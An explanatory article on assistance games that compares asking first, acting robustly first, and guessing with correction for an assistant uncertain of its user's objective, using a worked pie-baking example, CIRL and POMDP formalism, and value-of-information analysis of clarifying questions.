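# Ask First, Act Robustly First, or Guess and Be Corrected: How an Assistant Should Act Before It Knows the Objective

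## An assistant that does not know the objective

People often hand over a task before saying exactly what they want. An assistant, whether a kitchen robot or a program that writes code, must then decide how to act on incomplete instructions. AI researchers study this decision with a model called the assistance game, in which a person and a machine work toward a shared goal that only the person knows.

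*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, which Shah retold on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. The robot does not know whether Alice wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it cannot talk to her while she is at the office. If it guessed, it would have a good chance of being wrong. But the crust is the same for all three pies, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to get home, and ask her which filling she wants before adding it.

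The robot has three strategies. It can ask first, which means asking Alice before doing any work on the task and leaving the flour in the cupboard until she answers.

The robot can act robustly first, which means taking steps that are worthwhile under every candidate objective, such as making the crust, and postponing the choices that depend on what Alice wants. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the example of an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of likely customers before anyone has ordered.

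The assistant can also guess and be corrected, baking the pie Alice most likely wants and changing course if she objects. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without having seen the plan. The assistant builds the walls too tall. The player breaks one block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. The assistant also digs out the foundation once the player has outlined it, which requires very little knowledge of the finished house.

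The best strategy depends on numbers that the pie story leaves out, such as how long Alice takes to answer and how bad it is to waste a filling. Using these numbers requires a precise account of what the robot does and does not know.

### The objective and the belief

The objective, or reward function, measures how good each outcome is for the person. R denotes this function, and its parameter θ stands for whatever the assistant has not been told. In Alice's kitchen, θ can be apple, blueberry or cherry. It can also be much more complex. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that for a coding task, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. In their Minecraft game, θ is the complete block-by-block plan of a house, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

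The robot knows the form of R but not the value of θ. It knows that the right pie is good and the wrong one a disappointment, and it can work out what any action would be worth if θ were cherry or if θ were apple. Not knowing θ is called reward uncertainty, and the robot's belief is the probability it currently assigns to each candidate value.

The robot updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each candidate by the probability of seeing the evidence if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the robot starts at 0.5 for apple, 0.3 for blueberry and 0.2 for cherry, then notices that Alice left a bowl of cherries on the counter this morning. She would do that with probability 0.8 if she wanted a cherry pie and 0.2 otherwise, since she also eats cherries as a snack. The products are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.16, which sum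 to 0.32. Dividing each by 0.32 gives 0.31 for apple, 0.19 for blueberry and 0.50 for cherry.

Cherry has overtaken apple, although Alice has not answered any questions. In the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah builds a method on this kind of evidence. People have usually arranged the places they live in to suit themselves, so a robot can learn something about what they want from the arrangement.

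The update is only as good as the figures 0.8 and 0.2, which come from an assumption about how Alice behaves. If she leaves cherries out every morning whatever she wants for dinner, the two figures are equal and the belief should not change. A robot that guesses after seeing the cherries would then still pick the wrong pie half the time, while the crust is useful whatever the robot believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states more generally that how the belief changes depends on the human's whole policy, the rule by which the person picks actions, because that rule determines how likely each observation was.

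### The game and its parts

The usual definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their game is a tuple, a list of everything one has to specify before the problem is complete:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In Alice's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | how far along the pie is, whether Alice is home, whether a question awaits an answer |
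| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the robot | Alice answers, objects or gets on with her day; the robot mixes, fills, bakes, waits or asks |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | flour and butter become a crust; a baked pie stays baked |
| Θ | the possible values of θ | apple, blueberry, cherry |
| R | the reward function, which both players share | high for the pie Alice wants, low for another |
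| P₀ | the probabilities of each starting state and each θ | an empty counter; 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much of its worth a pie keeps for each step of delay |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Alice and the robot both know the probabilities of this draw, but only Alice sees θ. At every step, both see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. They aim to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the whole game, with later rewards discounted by γ.

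Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that nobody has to program the robot to be curious or Alice to be helpful, because they share a reward and both earn more when the robot learns θ or Alice teaches it. The robot learns Alice's tastes without adopting them. In the paper's example, a robot that watches people before work should learn that they want coffee, but it should not end up wanting coffee itself. Its objective, to do whatever is good for the human, stays fixed while its information about that objective improves.

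### Why a model of the human turns the game into a POMDP

A two-player game is awkward to solve because the robot's best action depends on what Alice will do, which may depend on how she expects the robot to interpret her action. Shah et al. remove this circularity by fixing Alice's policy in advance. They specify πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the probability that she takes action aᴴ in state s when her wish is θ. The robot can then treat her as part of its environment.

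What remains is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a step-by-step decision problem for a single decision maker who cannot see part of the situation. The construction is short. The full state becomes the pair (s, θ), where the robot sees s, never sees θ, and θ never changes. The chance of moving from s to a new state s′ after the robot's action aᴿ comes from averaging over what Alice might do:

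P(s′ given s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ given s, θ) · T(s′ given s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summed over her actions aᴴ

The robot then observes s′ and also Alice's action, and that action is evidence about θ.

Asking a question needs no special machinery in this setting because "ask about the filling" is just another robot action. It changes the state to one with a question pending, Alice's policy maps that state to an answer that depends on θ, and the robot updates on the answer by the same rule it applied to the bowl of cherries. The robot can therefore compare asking, kneading and waiting on the same scale.

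The robot also doesn't need to remember its full history, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. To reduce the problem to a POMDP without fixing Alice's policy, they imagine a coordinator who instructs both players before Alice learns θ. The solution is therefore the best the two could do with perfect coordination, which is more than one can expect of a real person.

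Treating the human's behavior as fixed can lead to a worse result, as another of their examples shows. A person makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Take θ = 0.51. Someone working alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. Suppose the robot starts out considering every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely and assumes that the person is working alone. After seeing two paperclips, it concludes that θ is above one half, 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred indifference and made 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 at the start but gains 4.1 later. People who know that a machine is learning from them have reason to act differently than they would alone, so a model fitted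 to people acting alone will produce wrong inferences about them.

### One policy or two phases

The older and more obvious design, two-phase reward learning, splits the work between two modules. The first interacts with the human to estimate the objective. The second maximises expected reward under that estimate, with no further questions. One example is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches complete demonstrations of a task and infers the reward function behind them.

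The two-phase design can account for uncertainty, since Shah says on TalkRL that the first module may pass on a whole probability distribution. But the design allows questions only in the first phase and work only in the second. If the learning phase ends while Alice is still at the office, the second module receives a probability of 0.50 for cherry, bakes a cherry pie and cannot use her complaint to correct the mistake. If the learning phase stays open until she gets home, the robot learns the right filling but has not started the pie. The design can therefore express asking first or guessing without correction, but not making the crust, waiting to ask Alice, and then adding the filling.

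That recipe is a conditional plan because its later steps depend on an answer the robot expects to receive. To choose it, the robot must predict, while it is still kneading, that Alice will come home and say what she wants. In Shah's terms, control uses a prediction of future learning, which it cannot do when control and learning are in separate modules.

Alternating between learning and acting does not fix this. Shah and his co-authors considered a version that alternates between, say, ten steps of learning and ten of acting, because people kept suggesting it to them. The modules still do not communicate. During its turn, the acting module plans as though the current belief were final, so after making the crust it goes straight on to the filling. It would stop between the two only if the schedule happened to switch there.

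Two-phase reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all communication comes first. The best unrestricted policy therefore scores at least as well as the best two-phase policy on the same problem, since it is free to imitate it. This result applies to ideal policies, which are hard to find because, as Shah acknowledges, POMDPs are very hard to solve.

Using a single policy for learning and acting also lets a robot put off questions until the answers matter. A robot designed only to learn θ may ask Alice what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed. The answers would reveal something about her preferences but probably wouldn't affect anything the robot does this week. A robot that plans and learns together can leave such questions for later. It can also help without asking, for example by fetching the mixing bowl when it sees Alice collecting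 ingredients for a pie. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) also argues for learning and assisting at once, because the assistant then reduces the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

Much of the current interest comes from a comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their responses. Laidlaw and colleagues object that training a system to produce highly rated single responses gives it little incentive to ask a clarifying question or hedge. Shah distinguishes how a system is trained from how it behaves afterward, and thinks human feedback could produce a machine of either design. The two positions are compatible, because the objection applies when raters score one response at a time and is weaker when they judge the outcome of a whole exchange.

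### Where the three strategies come from

The three-way choice predates the pie example. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) opens with an assistant that can see everything on a computer except its user's goal. The assistant might ask, take actions that help with the most likely goals, or take actions that help with a large number of possible goals. Fern and Tadepalli thought the "language mismatch" between people and computers made asking difficult, but that mismatch has shrunk a good deal now that assistants converse in ordinary sentences.

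They called their model a hidden-goal MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP with nothing hidden.) A person and an assistant take turns, the goal stays fixed for the episode, and the person follows a given policy that "need not be optimal in any sense". In one example, an assistant opens doors for someone walking through a grid of rooms toward a destination the assistant does not know. For a restricted class of these problems, in which unwanted help does no harm, they also bounded how much a simple guessing rule can lose.

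"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) presents the hidden-goal model as a special case of its own. It describes Fern and Tadepalli's line of work as treating the human as part of the environment, whereas its own model makes the human a second decision maker with reasons to teach. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author, later described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the formal version of one class of assistance games, a term he uses broadly.

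Shah and his co-authors returned to a fixed human policy in 2020. Shah does not claim the underlying idea is new and credits both earlier models. They wanted to explain why those models are preferable to reward learning. The paper won a best paper award at the Cooperative AI workshop at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

Researchers still use the framework, with changes to its assumptions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* keeps the hidden objective θ and a belief about it that the robot updates after each human action. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) no longer assumes that θ is fixed. The human and assistant play many rounds, and θ can change between rounds.

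## The three strategies costed in one example

Putting numbers on Alice's pie makes the three strategies comparable. The numbers below are illustrative and come from no published study. Suppose the robot gives apple a probability of 0.6, blueberry 0.3 and cherry 0.1. The right pie is worth 10 to Alice and a wrong one 0. The remaining quantities are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
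| k | steps needed to make the crust | 2 |
| m | steps needed to fill and bake the pie | 2 |
| T | steps that pass before the robot can reach Alice | 3 |
| d | cost of each step until Alice has the right pie | 0.5 |
| q | cost of asking her a question | 1 |
| c | cost of a correction | 1 |
| w | cost of the ingredients wasted on a wrong pie | 2 |

Once the robot can reach Alice, she answers any question immediately and truthfully. If the robot serves the wrong pie, she says which one she wanted and the robot starts again from flour. Because she names the right filling, it doesn't matter how the remaining 0.4 divides between blueberry and cherry. The only part of the robot's belief that affects the costs is p, the probability that its best guess is right.

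All three strategies end with Alice eating the right pie, so each earns the same 10 and only the costs differ.

### What each strategy costs

A robot that asks first waits three steps, asks, and then spends four steps on the crust, the filling and the baking. Alice gets her pie after seven steps.

Ask first: q + d(T + k + m) = 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5

A robot that acts robustly first makes the crust in the first two steps, waits one more step for Alice, asks, and then fills and bakes. It can add the filling only when the crust is ready and Alice has answered, so the longer of T and k determines when filling can start. The pie is ready after five steps.

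Robust first: q + d(max(T, k) + m) = 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5

A robot that guesses starts on an apple pie immediately and serves it after four steps, by which time Alice is home. If she wanted apple, the only cost is 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the delay. If she didn't, the robot needs another four steps. The delay then costs 4, the correction 1 and the wasted ingredients 2, for a total of 7.

Guess: 2p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − 5p, which is 4.0 at p = 0.6

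Subtracting these costs from 10 leaves 6.5 for robust first, 6.0 for guessing and 5.5 for asking first. The figure for guessing is an average, because on any one evening Alice gets either a quick pie at a cost of 2 or a slow one at a cost of 7.

Robust first beats ask first by d(T + k − max(T, k)) = d · min(T, k), which here is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The term min(T, k) is the amount of crust-making that fits into the time the robot would otherwise spend waiting. The probabilities don't appear in this formula, so the result holds however sure the robot is about the filling, provided every candidate pie uses the same crust.

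Only guessing has a cost that depends on p. That cost, 7 − 5p, is lower than robust first's 3.5 when p exceeds 0.7, and lower than ask first's 4.5 when p exceeds 0.5. At p = 0.6, the robot should guess if its only alternative is to wait for Alice to get home before starting, but not if it can make the crust and then ask.

Guessing and robust first both begin with the crust, so the robot doesn't have to choose between them until after two steps. Waiting one more step for Alice and asking her would then bring a loss of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Going ahead with apple carries a 0.4 chance of losing 5, an expected loss of 2, so the robot should wait. It should go ahead with apple if new evidence, such as an apple corer left on the counter, raises p above 0.7.

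### The rule behind the thresholds

Both thresholds follow from one formula, which is easiest to see in terms of regret, the shortfall against an assistant that knew the objective from the start. An informed robot would serve the right pie after four steps at a cost of 2. Ask first therefore has a regret of 2.5 and robust first a regret of 1.5. A guess has no regret when it is right and a regret of 5 when it is wrong, or 5(1 − p) on average. Guessing wins when

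p > 1 − (regret of the alternative) / (regret of a wrong guess)

which gives 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7 against robust first and 1 − 2.5/5 = 0.5 against ask first.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the same rule for a language model that can act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person. If a handover costs the person c_ℓ in time, a mistake costs c_w and a correct action costs nothing, the average cost is lowest when the model acts only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

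Their proof assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. They also show that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and a larger bias raises it more. A robot that put the probability of apple at 0.75 when it was really 0.6 would guess, and its average cost would be 4.0 instead of 3.5. This kind of error is common. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation, the models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

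People also seem to consider both how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) modeled when people ask a clarifying question, based on the regret they could expect from acting without asking. The model fit people's choices less well when it left out either the uncertainty or the severity of a mistake.

### What happens when the numbers change

Suppose Alice is already home, so that T = 0. Ask first and robust first now tie at a cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, because there is no waiting time in which to make the crust. A guess still costs 7 − 5p, so it beats them only if p is above 0.8. The threshold is high because asking Alice involves no wait, only the bother of the question.

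The table shows how the comparison changes as Alice becomes harder to reach.

| T | Ask first | Robust first | Guess at p = 0.6 | Guess beats ask first if p exceeds | Guess beats robust first if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

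Each step of waiting raises the cost of ask first. The cost of robust first stays at 3 until T passes 2, because the robot is busy with the crust until then. Beyond T = 4, a finished apple pie also has to wait for Alice, so all three costs rise together and the thresholds stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

The cost of a question, q, affects ask first and robust first equally. If the other numbers keep their original values, guessing costs less than robust first once q exceeds 1.5. The costs of a correction, c, and of wasted ingredients, w, apply only when a guess is wrong, and only their sum matters. If that sum fell from 3 to below 1.75, guessing would cost the least of the three strategies at p = 0.6.

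Greater impatience can make guessing less attractive, even though guessing gets a pie to the table soonest. Doubling d to 1 lowers the threshold for guessing over ask first from 0.5 to 0.43, but raises the threshold for guessing over robust first slightly, from 0.7 to 0.71. The second threshold rises because robust first leaves the robot idle for only one step, whereas a wrong guess adds four steps of baking.

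A longer crust favors robust first as long as the extra work fits into the wait. If the crust took three steps, ask first would total 5.0 and robust first would stay at 3.5. If each pie needed its own crust, there would be no shared work and the two strategies would be identical. A longer filling and baking stage, m, delays every strategy, but a wrong guess means going through it twice. With m = 4, guessing beats robust first only if p is above 0.75.

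The right pie's value of 10 doesn't affect any of these thresholds, because Alice always gets the right pie in the end.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The practice of choosing actions by comparing their expected costs is older than assistance games. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used expected utility to decide when a program should act for its user, ask, or do nothing. The program was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email client Outlook. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 emails. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

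Let p now stand for the probability that the user wants the service. Each option has one utility if the user wants it and another if not, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of acting is

p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

and the formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. Plotted against p, each option is a straight line, and the program should choose whichever line is highest at the current p. Horvitz gives the method without particular numbers, so the following utilities are again illustrative.

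| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the program couldn't ask, it should act when p is above 0.56, where the lines for acting and doing nothing cross. If it can ask, doing nothing is best below 0.3, asking is best between 0.3 and 0.875, and acting is best above 0.875. Asking is best in the middle range because it is tolerable for both kinds of user, although it is never the best response to either.

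The thresholds depend on the situation. When a user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls on a large screen, where the window gets in the way less, and when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also studied how long people read a message before opening the calendar, and had LookOut delay its offers accordingly.

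The pie example with Alice at home fits this scheme. If we treat costs as negative utilities, a guess has a utility of −2 if right and −7 if wrong, and asking has a utility of −3 either way. The lines cross at p = 0.8, the threshold found above. Doing nothing isn't a useful option here because Alice has already said she wants a pie, whereas Horvitz's program was unsure whether the user wanted help at all.

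The diagram of three lines also can't represent the crust, because it compares the options at a single moment and leaves out work that the program does now and builds on after an answer. But Horvitz did recommend something close to a robust step as a design principle, which was that an uncertain program should prefer "doing less" and get it right. When LookOut could not work out which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the user to pick the day. Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in the calendar, which made it easier to correct.

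A recent descendant of this analysis applies to robots that take spoken or written instructions. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, lets a robot execute an instruction, ask about it, or refuse it, and derives the thresholds from a table of losses that the operator fills in. Suppose an instruction is either clear or unsafe. In Derner's table, executing an unsafe instruction costs 20 and asking about it costs 2. Asking about a clear instruction costs 1 and refusing it costs 4. Correct actions cost nothing. The robot should execute only if the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds

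(20 − 2) / ((20 − 2) + (1 − 0)) = 18/19

and refuse only if that probability is below 2/5. In between it should ask.

Raising the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 moves the upper threshold from 18/19 to 98/99 and leaves the lower one at 2/5. The robot therefore asks more often but refuses no more often than before. Raising the cost of asking narrows the range in which it asks. When the choice is between a clear and an ambiguous instruction, doubling that cost lowers the threshold for execution from 5/6 to 5/7.

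Derner also proves a condition for when asking is best. The cost of the question plus the expected cost of what the robot does after the answer must be lower than the cost of the best action available without asking. For the pie with Alice at home, this means 1 + 2 < 7 − 5p, which again gives p < 0.8.

The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering the crust. It describes an assistant that can stay silent, ask, assist or act, where assisting means offering something the user can reject, such as a draft. It assigns separate penalties to interruptions, questions and mistaken actions, and treats the decision as a sequence of steps, as in a POMDP. Because the assistant can keep observing and act later, staying silent has option value, the value of keeping choices open until more is known, and making the crust preserves that value.

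### What the model leaves out

This example assumes that Alice's answers are perfect, which real answers aren't. Suppose that with probability e she misspeaks or the robot mishears, and that the robot does whatever it heard. A wrong pie then costs an extra 5, as it does after a bad guess, so robust first costs 3.5 + 5e and loses its advantage over guessing at e = 0.1. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyzes a choice between two possibilities in which asking has a fixed cost and the answer may be wrong. For an assistant that always obeys the answer, the expected cost is that fixed cost plus the probability of error. An assistant that combines the answer with what it already knew can do better, for instance by doubting a surprising reply.

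People may also not answer. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask about details missing from a request for an image. It recovered 78% of the missing details with simulated users who answered every question, and 69% with users who could lose patience and stop.

The crust always gets used in this example, but in other cases preparation can turn out to be useless. The steps an assistant takes before it hears the answer may also be impossible to undo. If there were time for only one pie, a wrong guess would leave Alice with something worth 0, so guessing would be worth 10p − 2 and would beat robust first only if p were above 0.85.

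Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much a late answer still helps. They removed information from the instructions for computer tasks and supplied it to language models partway through the work. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks using software tools, models that learned the missing goal 10% of the way through had a 0.78 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. For those that learned it 70% of the way through, the chance was 0.39, about the same as for models that never learned it. Late answers helped more in code repair, where models that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded with probability 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never did.

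## Asking first: what a question is worth

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. If the robot would bake an apple pie whatever Alice said, asking her would waste her time. The value of information measures this as the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. Gulati and colleagues trace the concept to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966), and Pranav M R and colleagues use it to define when one clarifying question is better than another.

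Let b be the robot's belief and U(θ, a) the worth of action a if the objective is θ. The best the robot can do now is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

If it asks a question and hears the answer y, its belief becomes b_y. The value of the question is

VoI = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b), summed over the possible answers y

Suppose the robot has time to bake only one pie, so it cannot redo a wrong filling. As before, the probabilities are 0.6 for apple, 0.3 for blueberry and 0.1 for cherry, and the right pie is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. For now, we ignore the drawbacks of asking. Without an answer, the robot should bake apple, which is worth 6 on average.

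If it asks Alice which filling she wants, it will always bake the right pie and get 10, so the open question is worth 4.

"Is it apple?" is worth less. Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the robot gets 10. If she says no, blueberry is three times as likely as cherry, so the robot bakes blueberry, for an expected 7.5. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 9, so the question is worth 3.

Asking "Is it cherry?" is worth only 1. With probability 0.1 the answer is yes, and the robot bakes a cherry pie worth 10 instead of a useless apple pie. If the answer is no, the probability of apple rises to two thirds, but the robot was going to bake apple anyway.

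The robot should ask if the value of the question exceeds the cost of getting an answer. In the cost model above, the question is worth 4, asking Alice costs 1, and waiting for her after the crust is ready costs another 0.5. That leaves a net gain of 2.5, so making the crust and asking yields 6.5, compared with 4.0 for a guess that nobody can correct.

### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

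If an answer is free and truthful, the robot can always ignore it and bake the apple pie, which is worth the same as not asking. Picking the best pie for each answer is worth at least as much.

The formal proof has three steps and uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one whose graph never bends downward, the inequality guarantees that the average of the function's values is at least as high as its value at the average input.

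1. For any single action, the expected value is a straight-line function of the belief. V(b) is the highest of these lines at each point, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex.
2. The beliefs the robot might hold after the answer average out to the belief it holds now: Σ P(y) · b_y = b. After "Is it apple?", for instance, the probability of blueberry is 0 if Alice says yes and 0.75 if she says no, and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.75 gives back the original 0.3.
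3. By Jensen's inequality, Σ P(y) · V(b_y) ≥ V(Σ P(y) · b_y) = V(b), so the value of information is never negative.

It is zero when one action remains best after every possible answer.

The proof assumes that asking carries no penalty and leaves the robot with the same actions and payoffs. It does not apply if, for example, the oven has gone cold by the time Alice replies. It also assumes that the robot chooses the best action for its new belief and that its probabilities are right, including the probability of each answer under each θ. Even answers that are sometimes false cannot lower the expected value if the robot knows how often each kind of error happens.

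The result also holds only on average. In the earlier cherry bowl example, the robot began with a 0.5 probability that Alice wanted apple, so without looking at the counter it would bake apple and average 5. If it looks, it bakes cherry when the bowl is there and apple when it isn't, and averages 5.6. But on one evening in ten, Alice wants apple and has left the cherries out as a snack, so looking leads the robot to bake the wrong pie.

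Wrong probabilities can make free evidence harmful. If Alice leaves cherries out every morning and the robot doesn't know this, it will bake cherry every evening. She wants cherry only one evening in five, so the robot will average 2, which is 3 less than if it hadn't looked at the counter.

### Information gain is a different measure

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) · log₂ b(θ), in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and the robot's belief about the filling has 1.30 bits.

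Suppose Alice also has a favorite plate color, which is equally likely to be blue or white whatever the filling. That preference is part of θ, so asking about it yields a full bit of information. But if all the clean plates are white, the pie will go on a white plate whatever she answers, so the question is worth nothing.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
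| Which filling? | 1.30 | 4 |
| Which plate colour? | 1.00 | 0 |
| Is it apple? | 0.97 | 3 |
| Is it blueberry? | 0.88 | 3 |
| Is it cherry? | 0.47 | 1 |

If a robot could ask only one of the last four questions and chose by information gain, it would ask about the plate. The two measures also disagree about apple and blueberry. "Is it apple?" removes more uncertainty than the blueberry question, but the two are worth the same because after either one, the robot bakes the wrong pie only if Alice wanted cherry. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object more generally that information gain doesn't account for how well the task will go.

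An even cruder approach is to ask whichever question has the least predictable answer. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of a system that is meant to learn someone's taste in films but asks about their favorite ice cream. The answer is very hard to predict, but it reveals nothing about films, so the question has zero information gain. Choosing questions by information gain would rule out this question but not the plate question, because the plate is part of what Alice wants.

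A question's value also depends on what the person will do with the result. In an example from Pranav M R and colleagues, a user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, the table probably matters more, though the food might seem the more obvious thing to ask about.

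Some systems combine the two measures. *SAILOR* (2026), which asks users for the missing parameters of an optimization problem, multiplies each question's information gain by 0.5 + 0.5s, where s is the parameter's current importance. Important parameters get more weight, but even an unimportant one gets at least 0.5. With s = 0 for the plate and s = 1 for the filling, the plate question would score 0.50 and "Is it cherry?" would score 0.47, although only the cherry question could improve the dinner.

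Information gain is easier to use in practice, though. The assistant doesn't have to estimate how good each outcome would be, and it doesn't have to work out a new plan for every possible answer, which can avoid a lot of work.

### Choosing by value or by uncertainty

Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. Their agent knows how its actions affect the world but not what its human operator wants, and it assigns probabilities to candidate reward functions. It can ask what the operator would do in a given situation, including one it has not reached.

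They compared two ways of picking the question. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) had introduced the first, Expected Myopic Gain, the year before. It applies the value of information to whole plans. For each possible answer, the agent works out which plan it would switch to and how much better that plan would do than the current one, then averages these gains over the answers. The method is "myopic" because it ignores any questions the agent might ask later. With the second method, Active Sampling, the agent asks about the situation in which it is least sure what the operator would do.

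The first test was Puddle World, a 21-by-21 grid with two centers that each give off either reward or penalty. The agent started in a corner with 2,500 candidate reward functions, and a computed optimal policy served as the operator. The researchers measured how far the agent's plan fell short of the operator's after each of up to five questions.

Expected Myopic Gain did best on the first question in every setting, as theory predicts. Its advantage on later questions depended on the discount factor. At 0.2, only the next few steps matter much, and Active Sampling did about as well as random questions because it selected uncertain squares regardless of distance. At 0.999, nearly all the value comes from staying near a goal after reaching it. Expected Myopic Gain therefore selected questions mostly about the area around the goal rather than the puddles on the way, and it again did better.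 Active Sampling did better only at 0.99, after four and five questions.

The second test was a simulated highway with 1,000 candidate reward functions. Computing time mattered here because Active Sampling could evaluate a question about 200 times faster than Expected Myopic Gain. When the agent had less than about three seconds to choose, Active Sampling found better questions because it could search through many more. With more time, Expected Myopic Gain did better. A hybrid did at least as well as both at every time limit. It used Active Sampling to rank 16 random questions and spent the remaining time estimating the value of the most promising ones.

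These results support using uncertainty to draw up a shortlist and value to choose from it. The operators were computer policies, so the experiments provide little evidence about which questions people find easy to answer. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) also reports that a different method of choosing questions outperformed information gain in a synthetic environment, an assistive robotics environment and a language task with real data.

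### More than one question

The result at 0.99 shows that picking the best question at each step doesn't always produce the best series of questions. Most practical methods still choose one question at a time, because planning a whole series in advance is intractable for all but small problems.

*Value of Information* (2026) sets out such a procedure for language models. The model proposes a few questions, samples plausible replies to each, and estimates how good its best action would be after each reply. It then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking, which gives the question's net value. It asks the question with the highest net value and repeats the process until no question has a positive net value or it reaches a fixed limit.

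If each question subtracts 1 from the robot's total, the robot would ask Alice which filling she wants, for a net gain of 3, and then stop. If she would answer only yes or no, it would first ask "Is it apple?", for a net gain of 2. After a no, the probability of blueberry is 0.75. Asking "Is it blueberry?" is then worth 2.5, more than the 1 it subtracts, so the robot should ask that too. It would ask 1.4 questions on average and end up with an average total of 8.6, compared with 9 for the open question.

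The procedure can stop too early when a question has little value on its own but leads to better ones, as Pranav M R and colleagues note. Suppose Alice wrote down her choice in one of several notebooks. Asking which notebook she used reveals nothing about the filling, so a robot that looks only one question ahead would value the answer at zero. But the answer would let it open the right notebook and read what she wrote.

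### Questions about situations that may never arise

The same calculation explains why a household robot shouldn't ask Alice about hiding from Martians. We have to multiply the value of her answer by the probability that the robot will need it. If a good hiding place would be worth 10,000 to Alice and the chance of a landing this year is one in a million, the question is worth at most 0.01, which is less than the 1 she would lose by being interrupted.

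On TalkRL, Shah gives an example of a sensible question: asking Alice what time she likes to have dinner. Suppose the robot's guess has a 0.4 chance of being wrong and a badly timed dinner lowers her utility by 0.5. The answer is then worth only 0.2 for one dinner, but 6 over a month of dinners.

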